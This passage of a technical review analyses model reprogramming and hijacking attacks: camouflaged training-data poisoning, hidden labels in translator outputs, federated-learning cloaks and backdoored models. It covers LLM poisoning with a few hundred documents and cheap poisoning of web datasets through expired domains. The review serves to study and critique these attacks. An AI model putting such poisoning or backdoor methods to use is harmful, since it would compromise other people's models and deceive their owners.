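In all these attacks, the new task used the same kind of data as the old one, or at least data already in image form. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues made image classifiers classify text and DNA in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021). Their program learns a small square of coloured pixels for each token and arranges the squares in rows in sequence order. A 384 by 384 pixel image holds 576 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, enough for a text of up to 576 words.

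This translator is much simpler than the five-token table. It gives a word the same square wherever the word appears, so a DNA alphabet of four letters needs only four squares, with 3,072 adjustable values in total at the smallest size. The translator can't compare a letter with its neighbours, so the victim model has to compute anything that depends on the order of the letters.

DNA is therefore a better test. One task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. A reprogrammed vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, reached 95.3% accuracy. A recurrent network trained from scratch reached 93.3%, and a classifier that counts short runs of letters reached 72.2%. The reprogrammed network's lead over the recurrent one amounts to about ten of the 490 test sequences. On a second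 DNA task, with sequences of 500 letters, the recurrent network did better, with 86.8% against 82.6% for the reprogrammed transformer.

The text results are weaker evidence of what the victim models contribute. Reprogrammed convolutional networks reached up to 93.5% on restaurant reviews and 90.5% on news topics, but simple word counts gave 92.5% and 90.9%. On film reviews, an untrained vision transformer outperformed every trained victim.

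The method also works when the victim model has fewer labels than the new task. Neekhara and colleagues let the attacker see the probabilities of only three ImageNet classes and trained a weighted sum to map them to 14 categories of encyclopaedia article. The vision transformer still classified 96.3% of the articles correctly.

Hiding the program in an ordinary photograph lowered accuracy on splice junctions only slightly, from 95.3% to 95.1%. On restaurant reviews, however, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 81.3%.

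Neekhara and colleagues present their results as a broader threat to public machine learning services, with captcha-solving as an example, but their attacker knows the victim model's architecture and weights. The experiments show that a model can process a kind of data its owner never considered. They leave open whether anyone could train an adversarial program through a paid interface.

### From attack to method

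Medical classification is an unusual goal for an attack, and Tsai and colleagues presented their method mainly as transfer learning for people who cannot modify a model. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022), an overview by one of the same researchers, traces the method to the 2018 attack but calls it simply "model reprogramming", although the procedure is the same. Its examples include speech models reused to classify other signals over time and language models reused for molecules. The number of values to train depends on the size of the input rather than the size of the model, which helps when data are scarce.

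Security researchers have also used reprogramming for defence. Chen, Li and Wu, in *Adversarially Reprogramming Pretrained Neural Networks for Data-limited and Cost-efficient Malware Detection*, used an ImageNet classifier to recognise malicious software. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, used reprogramming to disable backdoors in models from third parties. The defender assigns new meanings to the model's output labels and trains a second network to alter every input so that the model's answers are correct under the new assignment. Because the labels' meanings have changed, the altered inputs no longer need to resemble the originals, so the alteration can be strong enough to break up a hidden trigger.

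The survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability* treats reprogramming, prompt tuning and ordinary prompting as one family. All three leave the weights alone and change the model's input and how people interpret its output. Reprogramming usually learns a change to the input. Prompt tuning learns vectors and inserts them among the model's internal representations of the words, so it needs access to the model's internals. In prompting, a person writes instructions or examples in plain language, and nothing is trained.

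This grouping helps explain why elaborate query attacks matter less for recent models, since a user who wants GPT-4o to sort flowers can ask it to. But the grouping also stretches the idea of hijacking. Reading digits is plainly different from an animal classifier's one original task, whereas the owner of a general chatbot built it to take on whatever tasks users describe, so a new task alone is no sign of misuse. For a chatbot, the relevant test is whether the instruction gets around a restriction, as in prompt injection.

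*ReproMIA* belongs to both traditions. It hijacks a victim model to reveal whether a given record was in the model's training data. For language models, it uses examples whose membership is already known to learn a short series of vectors to place before the text. These vectors widen the gap between the model's scores for training texts and other texts.

On the WikiMIA benchmark, the average AUC was between 92% and 94%, depending on text length. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random training text above a random text that was not in the training data, so 50% is guessing. On MIMIR, a harder benchmark, the averages were only 50% to 54%. WikiMIA separates training texts from other texts by date, while MIMIR draws both from the same source and makes them as similar as possible. Much of the high score on WikiMIA may therefore come from distinguishing older texts from newer ones, which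 a learned probe could do without detecting any memory of a particular text.

The paper calls the technique an attack on privacy and a tool for privacy audits. Both descriptions are accurate, because an intruder and the model's owner would run the same computation.

### When reprogramming is an attack

Suppose a researcher pays Clarifai's normal price and reprograms its moderation service to sort brain scans for a study. The task is harmless only as research, since a classifier that is wrong one time in three would harm patients in a clinic. Other papers describe the same procedure as a threat. It might count as an attack because the owner did not permit it, because the task is forbidden, or because the customer hid it.

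The obvious test of whether reprogramming is an attack is whether the provider permits it. Chen says that researchers first classed reprogramming as adversarial because an attacker could repurpose a model "without notice of the model provider". But customers rarely tell a provider what they do with its answers, so a lack of notice doesn't show that the provider has refused permission. Tsai and colleagues assume only the access of a regular user, who may submit any image and read the scores. The researcher does the same and pays for every query. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* warns of the theft of computational resources, but here the provider has sold the computation at its own price. Theft would require a stolen account, an abused free allowance or something similar.

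The same paper also mentions tasks that violate the provider's code of ethics. This explains why solving captchas for a spammer is wrong, and it gives the provider a real grievance if its name becomes attached to the result. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* notes that nobody has settled who is liable when a user gets a prompt from someone else and it makes a company's model cause harm. Still, the task mostly determines whether the use is wrong. Sorting brain scans for a study is not wrong on any computer, and solving captchas for spammers would be just as wrong if the spammers used their own.

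Concealment is an even weaker test of misuse. A spammer who uploads captchas openly is still misusing the service, and a hospital might disguise its scans to protect patients. Hiding the input can be evidence of bad intent, but it does not turn a permitted use into an attack. The label mapping is no better as evidence, because it always stays on the customer's computer, even when the use is innocent.

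A narrower version of the permission test is the most defensible. Reprogramming wrongs the owner if it breaks a condition the owner has set, or takes without payment something the owner sells. By this standard, the researcher is an ordinary customer unless Clarifai's terms rule out the use, but sending the same images from a stolen account would be abuse. The images and the accuracy on the hijacking task can be identical in both cases, so an operator who detects unusual queries still has to find out whether the customer was allowed to send them.

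## Hijacking a model through camouflaged training data

Reprogramming can only use what the victim model has already learned. If an attacker can slip examples of the hijacking task into the training data, the model learns that task during the owner's training run, and nobody has to search for an adversarial program afterwards. Salem and colleagues presented an attack based on this idea at the NDSS security conference in 2022.

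### What the attacker needs

The attacker does not know the victim model's architecture or weights and cannot control how the owner trains it. They can add labelled images to the training set and, once the model is in service, send it images and read the top label. Salem and colleagues say their only assumption about the victim is that its training data can be poisoned, so the attack should work wherever data poisoning does. Their main example is federated learning, in which many participants train one model together without pooling their data.

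The attacker also needs two collections of images. The hijacking dataset contains labelled examples of the task the attacker wants done. The hijackee dataset contains pictures that resemble the victim's and serve as the disguise. Any pictures will do in principle, but the experiments took them from the victim's own dataset, which is the most favourable case for the attacker.

The simplest attack would add the hijacking images as they are. But an owner who opened a folder of animals and vehicles and found thousands of handwritten digits labelled "ship" would know at once that something was wrong. Salem and colleagues therefore set four requirements:

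1. The hijacked model performs its original task about as well as a clean model, or better.
2. The attacker disguises the hijacking images to look like the hijackee images.
3. The hijacked model classifies the disguised images correctly.
4. The hijacked model does far worse, ideally no better than guessing, on hijacking images without the disguise.

Without the fourth requirement, someone could easily discover the hidden task by submitting plain digits to an animal classifier and noticing that every 3 came back as "cat". When the requirement is met, only someone with the attacker's disguising tool can use the hidden task.

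### The Camouflager

That tool is a neural network called the Camouflager. It has two encoders, which compress images into lists of numbers, and one decoder, which turns such lists back into an image. The encoder E_o reads a hijackee image x_o, and the encoder E_h reads a hijacking image x_h. The decoder D takes both lists and draws the camouflaged image x_c:

x_c = D(E_o(x_o), E_h(x_h))

Each of the three parts has only four layers. Judging by the layer sizes, they have about 580,000 weights in total, compared with roughly 11 million in ResNet18, the victim model in the main experiments.

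The camouflaged image should look like x_o, but a network should still be able to tell from it what x_h was. Salem and colleagues measure each aim with its own loss:

visual loss = ‖x_c − x_o‖

semantic loss = ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

The double bars stand for the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between matching entries. For example, the distance between pixel values of (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. The feature extractor F is a ready-made network that turns an image into features. The attacker cannot see inside the victim model, so Salem and colleagues used the second-to-last layer of another network, MobileNetV2, and relied on different image networks picking up similar features.

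In the basic version, which they call the Chameleon attack, the Camouflager learns to minimise the sum of the two losses:

L = ‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

In each pass through the data, the attacker pairs hijacking images with hijackee images at random, so that the Camouflager learns to hide any digit in any photograph. Neither loss uses the labels of the hijacking task, so the Camouflager never learns which digit each image shows. The victim model has to learn this from the poisoned training data.

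### When the two kinds of image look alike

This sum works well for hiding digits in photographs but less well for hiding faces in them. If the Camouflager just copies the hijackee image, the visual loss is zero and the semantic loss is the distance d between the features of the hijackee and hijacking images. A handwritten digit and a photograph of a ship have very different features, so copying results in a high loss. The features of a face and a photograph of a dog are closer together, so carrying over features of the face can reduce the loss by less.

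The second version, the Adverse Chameleon attack, adds an adverse semantic loss that pushes the features of the camouflaged image away from those of the hijackee image. Training tries to make this distance large, so it enters the sum with a minus sign:

L = ‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖ − ‖F(x_c) − F(x_o)‖

If d is 4, the two feature terms come to 4 − 0 = 4 for a pure copy of the hijackee image and 0 − 4 = −4 for an image with exactly the features of the face. Moving from the first to the second lowers the loss by 8, compared with 4 under the basic version, so the extra term doubles the reward for carrying over the face's features. The extra term cannot push the features endlessly far from both images, because by the triangle inequality the two terms never add up to less than −d.

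Doubling the weight of the semantic loss would give the same reward between these two points. Salem and colleagues left the weighting of the losses to future work, so their results do not show whether the adverse loss has any effect beyond that of a larger weight on the semantic loss.

### One digit from disguise to answer

Suppose the victim model is meant to classify the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the attacker wants it to recognise MNIST digits. If the attacker pairs the labels in order, 0 corresponds to aeroplane, 1 to automobile, 2 to bird, 3 to cat, and so on.

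The attacker takes a handwritten 3, enlarges it from 28 to 224 pixels wide and copies its grey values into the three colour channels. The Camouflager combines it with a photograph of a ship. The result looks like the ship with odd blemishes, and the attacker labels it "cat". The attacker makes 40,000 such images from different digits and adds them to the training set.

The owner trains the model on all the data. Ordinary pictures of ships are still labeled "ship", so the network learns to name ships. It also learns to answer "cat" when a picture has the blemishes that go with a 3, whatever the picture seems to show.

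Once the model is deployed, the attacker can use it to classify a new handwritten 3. They camouflage the digit, perhaps with a photograph of a truck this time, and submit the result. The model outputs "cat", which corresponds to 3 in the label mapping. Accuracy on undisguised digits was only about 10%, close to random, so the model had learned to recognize the marks that the Camouflager makes rather than handwriting itself.

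### How well it works

Salem and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They combined three yes-or-no CelebA attributes (heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, and smiling) into a task with eight classes. They trained a clean model for each original task, and ran the attack with undisguised images as an upper bound on what the disguised ones might achieve. They used the basic attack for digits and the adverse version for the other two pairings. All figures in the table are accuracies in per cent.

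| Hijacking task | Original task | Hijacking task, undisguised | Hijacking task, camouflaged | Original task, clean model | Original task, hijacked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| MNIST | CelebA | 99.7 | 99.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 86.8 | 58.6 or 56.8 | 80.4 | 84.2 |

Camouflaged digits barely affect the models' performance on their original tasks. The CIFAR-10 model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, and the CelebA model improves slightly. Salem and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation, meaning that the extra data kept the model from overfitting.

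The paper contradicts itself about the last two rows. The introduction gives 58.6% for CIFAR-10 as the hijacking task and 73.7% for CelebA. The conclusion and the later tests that vary the amount of data also give 73.7% for CelebA hidden in a CIFAR-10 model. But the main results section gives 73.7% for CIFAR-10 hidden in a CelebA model and 56.8% for CelebA hidden in a CIFAR-10 model.

The table agrees with the introduction and conclusion, and other numbers support them. The basic attack reached 65.7% with CelebA hidden in CIFAR-10, which is 14.3 points below the undisguised attack according to the same results section. That puts the undisguised attack at 80.0%, the figure that appears beside 73.7%. The two pairings were therefore probably swapped by mistake in the main results section. It is impossible to tell whether the lower score is 58.6% or 56.8%, and one may be a misprint of the other.

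On this reading, the adverse loss raised accuracy on the CelebA task from 65.7% to 73.7%, closing more than half of the gap to the undisguised attack. It also lowered accuracy on the victim's original task by 3.8 points, which an owner with a clean model for comparison might notice. The CelebA score is less impressive than it looks because some of the eight classes are much more common than others. Always guessing the most common class would score higher than the 12.5% expected from guessing evenly among them.

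The attack also worked when GoogLeNet or VGG16 replaced ResNet18 as the victim, with accuracy above 99% for digits and above 70% for CelebA. The attacker can also reuse Camouflagers. Those trained on CIFAR-10 images still worked on a victim that classifies CIFAR-100 images, with 99.5% accuracy for digits and 76.3% for CelebA.

The choice of feature extractor matters more. When Salem and colleagues replaced MobileNetV2 with MnasNet, another small image network, accuracy fell to 80.7% on digits and 60.5% on CelebA. They expect any reasonably good extractor to work, but the 18-point drop on the easiest task suggests that an attacker would first have to test several on their own model.

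The number of hijackee images also mattered. For CelebA hidden in CIFAR-10, ten images gave 44.7%, a hundred gave 60.5% and a thousand gave 73.7%, but ten thousand gave only 65.8%. Perhaps a Camouflager this small cannot learn to hide faces in so many different pictures.

### What the disguise does not hide

The camouflaged images are closer to the owner's pictures than plain digits are, by Salem and colleagues' distance measure, but the researchers acknowledge that they have visible, unnatural artefacts. They suggest using a larger network, putting more weight on the visual loss or adding a second network that penalises unnatural images, but they tested none of these.

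The labels are a bigger giveaway. Because the attacker pairs digits with photographs at random, a camouflaged digit's label fits the visible picture only about one time in ten. Among 40,000 camouflaged images, about 36,000 would have an obviously wrong label, such as a ship labelled "cat". That is 40% of a training set of 90,000 images. Even an owner who didn't suspect hijacking could notice this, since 20 images chosen at random would be expected to include about eight wrong labels.

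Research on backdoors had already faced this problem. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) showed that a simple check could detect standard poisoned images by their wrong labels, and argued that people inspecting the data would notice them. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call such poison "dirty-label" and list dataset cleaning as one effective defence against much of it.

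If the attacker avoided the problem by always hiding a 3 in a photograph of a cat, the victim could predict the label from the picture alone and would have no reason to learn the hidden marks. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* deals with the same difficulty by making the poisoned pictures harder to classify, so that the model has to rely on the trigger. The attack of Salem and colleagues uses the wrong labels to force the victim to learn the second task, so the attacker cannot simply correct them.

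Repetition is another clue. The 40,000 camouflaged images were made from about 1,000 hijackee pictures, so each picture appears around 40 times in slightly different forms and with conflicting labels. A search for near-duplicates would probably find them. An attacker could use more pictures, but accuracy was lower in the one test that used 10,000.

Many owners train on data they have never inspected, and they may notice neither the artefacts nor the labels. But these owners would also miss undisguised digits, which work better and require no Camouflager. The disguise is therefore useful mainly against an owner who glances at the pictures without comparing them with their labels.

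### How much poison it takes

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 40,000 camouflaged ones make up about 44% of the victim's training set. The CelebA victim is trained on 40,000 original faces, so camouflaged images make up half of its training set.

Salem and colleagues then tried smaller amounts of camouflaged data on the CIFAR-10 victim. With 10,000 camouflaged digits, or 17% of the training set, accuracy on the digits was still 99%. This was the smallest amount they tried, so the minimum may be much lower. The CelebA task needed more data, and with 20,000 camouflaged images, about 29% of the training set, accuracy on it fell from 73.7% to 63.2%. The victim's accuracy on its original task rose by less than a percentage point.

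The smallest share of training data that Salem and colleagues tested is about twenty times the largest share that two studies estimate an attacker could poison in real datasets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets that consist of web addresses with captions or labels. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and whoever buys such a domain can replace the images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten popular datasets. For text, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) estimates that tampering with Wikipedia could poison up to 0.27% of a language model's training data.

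The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data, though. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The same 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size, although the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

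If hijacking worked the same way, it would be cheap. Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, would cost $60. That share is about 40,000 images, the same number that Salem and colleagues used.

There is good reason to doubt that the result carries over to hijacking, because a backdoor of this kind teaches a model one response to one phrase, while a hijacking task requires it to learn to classify new inputs. More varied tasks need more examples, as the drop for CelebA shows. Still, Salem and colleagues did not test their poisoned examples in a much larger dataset, so the question is open.

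An attacker who buys domains also cannot choose the labels, which the dataset's index fixes, but only needs to know them. If the index labels the image at an address "cat", the attacker can serve a camouflaged 3 from it, since 3 is the digit that "cat" stands for. This would be harder with LAION-400M, because its free-text captions do not sort images into a fixed list of classes.

The attack failed when it was tested directly in federated learning, the setting that Salem and colleagues give as a concrete example. In *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a shared model with 50 participants, one of them malicious. In each round the server picked five participants and averaged their updates. The attacker poisoned their data in round 150 of 200, once with plain hijacking images and once with disguised ones. In the finished model, accuracy on digits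 hidden in CIFAR-10 was around 10%, no better than guessing, because honest participants' updates over the last 50 rounds had erased the second task. Across all the pairings and networks they tried, poisoning attacks reached only 5% to 22% accuracy.

The test was hard for the attacker, who sent a poisoned update in only one round and honest updates after that. An attacker who sent poisoned updates every time the server picked them, until training ended, might do better. Still, the test shows that a participant in shared training cannot count on the attack working.

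Ordinary poisoning access is therefore enough only if it includes supplying a sixth to a half of the training data, with labels the attacker chooses. A company that sells labelled images or a contractor who collects them might have this access. These experiments do not show whether someone who can only tamper with a few web pages could hijack a model. Shi and colleagues later treated the large number of samples as the main weakness of earlier hijacking attacks, and assumed an attacker who publishes the dataset.

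### No more classes than the victim has

The hijacking task still cannot have more classes than the original task, because poisoned data can change what the victim model's labels mean to the attacker but not how many labels there are.

Salem and colleagues propose a way around this with two queries per image. Suppose a victim model has ten labels and the attacker wants to use it to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet, numbered 0 to 25. The attacker splits the letters into three groups, 0 to 9, 10 to 19 and 20 to 25, and assigns each group a coloured square to put in the corner of the image. The attacker then poisons the training data with camouflaged letters, both with and without squares. Those without a square have their group's number as the label, and those with their group's square have the last digit of the letter's number.

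To read a P, which is number 15, the attacker first submits the camouflaged letter without a square. The victim model should output 1, for the middle group. The attacker then adds that group's square and resubmits the image, and the model should output 5. Together, the two outputs give 15. Both usually have to be right, so if each were right 90% of the time, the attacker would read about 81% of the letters correctly.

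The scheme performed far worse in practice, with accuracy below 30% when Salem and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits hidden in CIFAR-10. The task did not need the scheme, since ten digits fit into ten labels, and the ordinary attack had classified 99% of the digits correctly with one query per image. One likely reason for the failure is that the victim model must learn to label the same camouflaged digit differently depending on a small square, which is much harder. *CAMH* later removed the label limit, but it assumes an attacker who controls the whole training process.

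Two of the four main experiments seem to break the limit. The CelebA victim has eight classes, while MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten each. A one-to-one mapping would leave at least two digits without a label, so the victim could classify at most about 80% of the digits correctly. Yet the reported accuracy is 99.5%. The undisguised attack with CIFAR-10 reached 86.8%, when the ceiling should also be 80%.

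Perhaps Salem and colleagues used only eight of the ten classes, or gave the CelebA model two spare labels. Spare labels would be a serious flaw, because the owner of an eight-class model has no reason to add labels for an attacker. The paper does not explain the mismatch, and in May 2024 the repository it cites for its code, AhmedSalem2's *Model Hijacking*, contained only a notice that the code would follow soon.

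## Later training-time attacks on text, shared training, larger tasks and distilled data

The 2021 attack works only on images, needs a large share of the training data, and cannot give the victim model a task with more classes than the model already has. Later attacks remove one or another of these limits, but most require the attacker to have more control over the victim's training or to do more of the work.

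### Hiding a label in a translation

Changes to text are harder to hide than faint marks in a photograph, because a changed word is visible and may alter the sentence's meaning. The Ditto attack, introduced in *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023), therefore leaves the victim model's inputs unchanged and hides the second task in its outputs. It can make an English-to-German translator classify film reviews as positive or negative. The translator still returns German, but its choice of small words indicates the classification.

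The attacker has to add examples to the training data and needs a public tool that does the same task as the victim model, such as Google Translate. They do not need to know anything about the victim model's design.

To prepare the poison, the attacker takes a list of 232 German stopwords, which are very common words such as articles and conjunctions, and divides them at random into a positive and a negative set. Google Translate supplies an ordinary translation of each labelled review. The attacker then edits the translation so that it contains more words from the set that matches the review's label. The edits come from a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from its context. At each position, the attacker hides a word or opens a gap, and the model proposes words that would fit. Each edited sentence gets a score:

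score = similarity to the ordinary translation + (words from the matching set ÷ length of the sentence)

The highest-scoring sentence goes into the next round of edits, and short reviews go through five rounds. In one of the paper's examples, "der Libelle ist schlimmer" ("of the dragonfly is worse") becomes "jener Libelle wird schlimmer" ("of that dragonfly becomes worse"), and later in the sentence "oder" ("or") becomes "aber" ("but").

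Once the victim model is deployed, the attacker submits an unaltered review and checks which set contains more of the stopwords in the translation. Each stopword has a weight of 1 minus its share of all stopwords, which is meant to make rare words count for more. But even a word that made up 10% of all stopwords would have a weight of 0.9, so the rule is close to a plain count.

The table compares the percentage accuracy of the hijacked models with that of BART, a language model that Si and colleagues trained directly for each hijacking task.

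| Original task | Hijacking task | Classes | Hijacked model | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Sentences from film reviews | 2 | 84.6 | 94.4 |
| Translation | Mood of tweets | 3 | 55.3 | 69.1 |
| Translation | News topics | 4 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| Translation | Whether a passage answers a question | 2 | 82.3 | 92.0 |
| Summarisation | Sentences from film reviews | 2 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| Summarisation | Whole film reviews | 2 | 92.7 | 95.5 |
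| Continuing a text | Sentences from film reviews | 2 | 67.5 | 94.4 |

The last result was weak and came from GPT-2, which continues whatever text it receives. Si and colleagues think such a model has more freedom in what it writes and so produces fewer marker words.

Hijacking barely reduced the model's performance on ordinary translation. When the hijacking task used film reviews, the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, fell from 28.5 to 28.2.

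The translations of the film reviews are less innocuous than Si and colleagues suggest. The clean and hijacked translators scored almost the same on them, at 28.4 and 28.3, but the reference translations came from Google Translate, whose output the attacker had also edited to make the poisoned data. With only one round of edits, the hijacked translator scored 41.9, presumably because it had learned to imitate Google Translate. Its score fell to 28.3 with five rounds and 14.9 with ten, while its accuracy on the hijacking task rose from 53% to 85% and then 89%. By the fifth round, the attacker had changed about 55% of the words, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the errors as minor.

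Because the attacker's inputs carry no trigger, other people who use the hijacked translator on a film review are also liable to get German with bad grammar. Ditto drops Salem and colleagues' requirement that the hidden task work only on disguised inputs.

Of the poisoning attacks that followed the 2021 one, Ditto requires the least of the attacker. The share of poisoned data is much smaller than in the image attack. Si and colleagues added 63,450 altered pairs to about 4.5 million ordinary ones, or 1.4%. (The paper gives 0.0139%, which is a hundred times too low.) With half as many pairs, accuracy fell to 75.8%, and with a tenth it was 52.9%, little better than guessing. The share is low mostly because the victim's dataset is large, since the earlier attack used fewer poisoned examples, 40,000 images. Still, half the poison is 0.7% of the data, which is within the range that Carlini and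 colleagues estimated an attacker could control in some web-scale image datasets. An outsider could also plausibly publish film reviews in two languages and wait for someone to collect them.

The class limit does not apply in the same form to a translation model, because it has no fixed list of labels. Ten stopwords per class gave 85.9% accuracy with two classes, so 232 stopwords might be enough for around 23 classes, though Si and colleagues tried no more than four.

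### Putting text into an image classifier

In Ditto, the original task and the hijacking task both use text. *Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024) hides a text task in an image classifier, so that a network trained to name animals and vehicles also sorts restaurant reviews by star rating. The attacker again needs only to poison the training data, and the hijacking task can have no more classes than the original task.

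The disguising tool, called the Blender, extends the Camouflager of the 2021 attack. BERT, a language model, turns the sentence into a list of features. A small network called the adapter reshapes those features so they can be combined with an ordinary photograph, and an encoder and decoder turn the combination into a new picture. Training makes the new picture closer to the photograph in its pixels and to the sentence in its features. The attacker labels the picture according to the sentence. For example, a one-star review of a dentist goes into the CIFAR-10 training set as a picture labelled "airplane".

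Zhang and colleagues made 5,000 such pictures from only 100 photographs. The pictures made up about 8% of the training data for a digit classifier and 9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They made up half of the training data for STL-10, another set of object photographs, because it has only 5,000 labelled training images. The hijacked classifiers sorted Chinese news into five subjects with 94 to 95% accuracy and gave restaurant reviews the right number of stars 65 to 68% of the time. Both accuracies were within four percentage points of those of a language classifier trained on the full text datasets. Accuracy on the original tasks fell by less than two points.

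The victim may have done little of this itself. Before building the Blender, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the hijacking task, so its features already separate five-star reviews from one-star ones. The attacker then runs BERT on every new sentence to make the picture. Even the smaller standard version of BERT has about ten times as many weights as the ResNet18 victim. An attacker who has the fine-tuned BERT has already done the hard part of the task and could get the answer by adding one more layer to it.

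Two of the experiments support this reading. Without the fine-tuning, accuracy on the hijacking task dropped sharply. The attack also worked as well as before when the victim was a simple fully connected network with only 53% accuracy on its own task. Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail because such a network would lack spare capacity, and they concluded that weak models are vulnerable too. A simpler explanation is that the picture already contains the answer in a form that even a weak network can use.

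One result suggests otherwise. A Blender trained on the restaurant reviews reached 93% accuracy on the news, and one trained on the news reached 66% on the reviews. The paper does not say whether BERT was tuned again for the second task. If it was not, its features cannot have already encoded the answers to that task, although they would still have reflected most of the language processing.

The attack makes little sense as parasitic computing because the attacker uses more computation per query than they obtain from the victim. It could still link the owner to somebody else's task, which Zhang and colleagues call the main threat.

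### A federated attack that poisons nothing

Li and colleagues found that poisoning failed in federated learning when a single participant tried it once, because later honest updates erased the second task. They proposed an alternative called HijackFL, in which the malicious participant trains on honest data and sends honest updates in every round. The attack therefore neither poisons the shared model nor changes its accuracy on the original task.

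What the participant gains from taking part is a copy of the model. They use it to compute patterns, called cloaks, which they later blend into the images they submit to the finished model. A cloaked image is an even mix of the two:

cloaked image = 0.5 × image + 0.5 × cloak

There is a separate cloak for each class of the hijacking task. Suppose that the label "cat" is to stand for the digit 3. The attacker first adjusts random noise until the copied model is at least 99% sure that it shows a cat, and records the features that the noise produces. These are the target features for "cat". The attacker prepares a second target in the same way for a label that stands for no digit, say "truck". Then they adjust the cloak for 3 so as to minimise

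distance(features of a cloaked 3, "cat" target) + 1.2 × distance(features of any other cloaked digit, "truck" target)

The second term keeps a strong cloak from making the model answer "cat" regardless of the image beneath it. With both terms, the cloak makes the model answer "cat" for a 3 and "truck" for everything else.

To classify an unknown digit, the attacker has to try every cloak, which takes nine queries for nine digits, and then pick the digit whose label receives the highest probability. A ten-class victim can handle at most nine digits because one label has to mean "none of these".

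Li and colleagues computed the cloaks at round 150 of 200 and tested them on the final model. With ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack classified nine digits with 92.75% accuracy and nine kinds of traffic sign with 75.5%. With MobileNet-V2, accuracy on the same tasks was only 59.0% and 50.6%. Cloaks from earlier rounds did worse because the model kept changing after the attacker copied it. For traffic signs on ResNet-18, pairing each kind of sign with a label the model already tended to give it raised accuracy from 43.9% to 75.5%.

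The paper contrasts the 92.75% with about 10% for poisoning, but poisoning tries to change the shared model, whereas HijackFL changes only the queries. HijackFL is much closer to adversarial reprogramming with white-box access to a slightly outdated copy of the model. By the definitions used here, it is an inference-time attack prepared during training.

Li and colleagues distinguish it from reprogramming because it uses several patterns instead of one. They report that a single cloak for all classes gave about 12% accuracy, close to guessing. This is weak evidence against reprogramming because they optimised cloaks for only 100 steps and laid them over the digit, whereas Elsayed and colleagues trained a single border for 60,000 steps and classified digits with 95 to 98% accuracy.

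A participant who already has a copy of the model gains only the use of the owner's hardware and name by querying the deployed version. The same was true of the white-box attacks of 2018.

### More classes than the victim has

Salem and colleagues had worked around the class limit by using two queries per image, but this reached less than 30% accuracy. *CAMH*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, removes the limit by assuming a much stronger attacker, who controls all of the victim's training. This could be a contractor who trains models for a company, or someone who uploads a finished model to a public marketplace such as Hugging Face. The owner never sees the hijacking images, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise them.

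The attacker must also be able to read the deployed victim model's logits. The attacker feeds these into a private layer, which they train together with the model and keep when they hand the model over. If the victim has ten classes and the hijacking task has 43, the private layer computes 43 weighted sums of the ten logits, and the largest sum determines the predicted class. The layer has 430 weights, plus a constant for each sum.

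Ten numbers can separate 43 classes because the layer uses their values, not just which one is largest. In principle, even two numbers would be enough. If the model placed the 43 classes at different points around a circle, each class could have a weighted sum that was largest at its own point. In practice, the classes crowd together as more are added, and mistakes become more common.

Returning only the top label would defeat this attack, but returning every probability would not, because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all classes.

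The attacker also trains a noise pattern, δ, which they add to every image of the hijacking task to bring it closer to what the model expects. With f for the model and h for the private layer, the answer to an image x is

h(f(x + δ))

This resembles an adversarial program, except that the attacker can shape the model as well as the pattern. Training has to serve both tasks, and the attack balances them with what the paper calls dual-loop optimisation. In each pass, the attacker:

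1. adjusts the model's weights on the original task;
2. adjusts the private layer on the hijacking task, with the noise added to the images;
3. adjusts the noise on the hijacking task.

The text of *CAMH* says that the second step also adjusts the model's weights, but the pseudocode changes only the private layer. If the pseudocode were complete, the model would never learn the hijacking task, and the attack would amount to reprogramming with a trained output layer. The text is probably right, because *CAMH* credits the additional data for cases where accuracy on the original task improved.

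The hijacked models kept about 98% or more of a clean model's accuracy on the original task. Results on the hijacking task depended on how similar the two tasks were. A network for reading house numbers learned 43 kinds of traffic sign and reached 85% of the accuracy of a network trained only on signs, or about 79% of signs correct. When the original task was handwritten digits, which are grey and much plainer, the figure fell but stayed above 60% on ResNet18. ResNet34, a deeper network, did nearly ten points better on that pair.

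The evidence for the private layer comes from the larger tasks, because the test that removed each component used two ten-class tasks, which don't need the layer. The victim model classified handwritten digits, and the hijacking task was to classify house numbers. The table gives accuracy on the hijacking task as a percentage of a dedicated model's accuracy.

| Components | ResNet18 | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|
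| Neither | 92.2 | 88.4 |
| Noise only | 93.6 | 91.6 |
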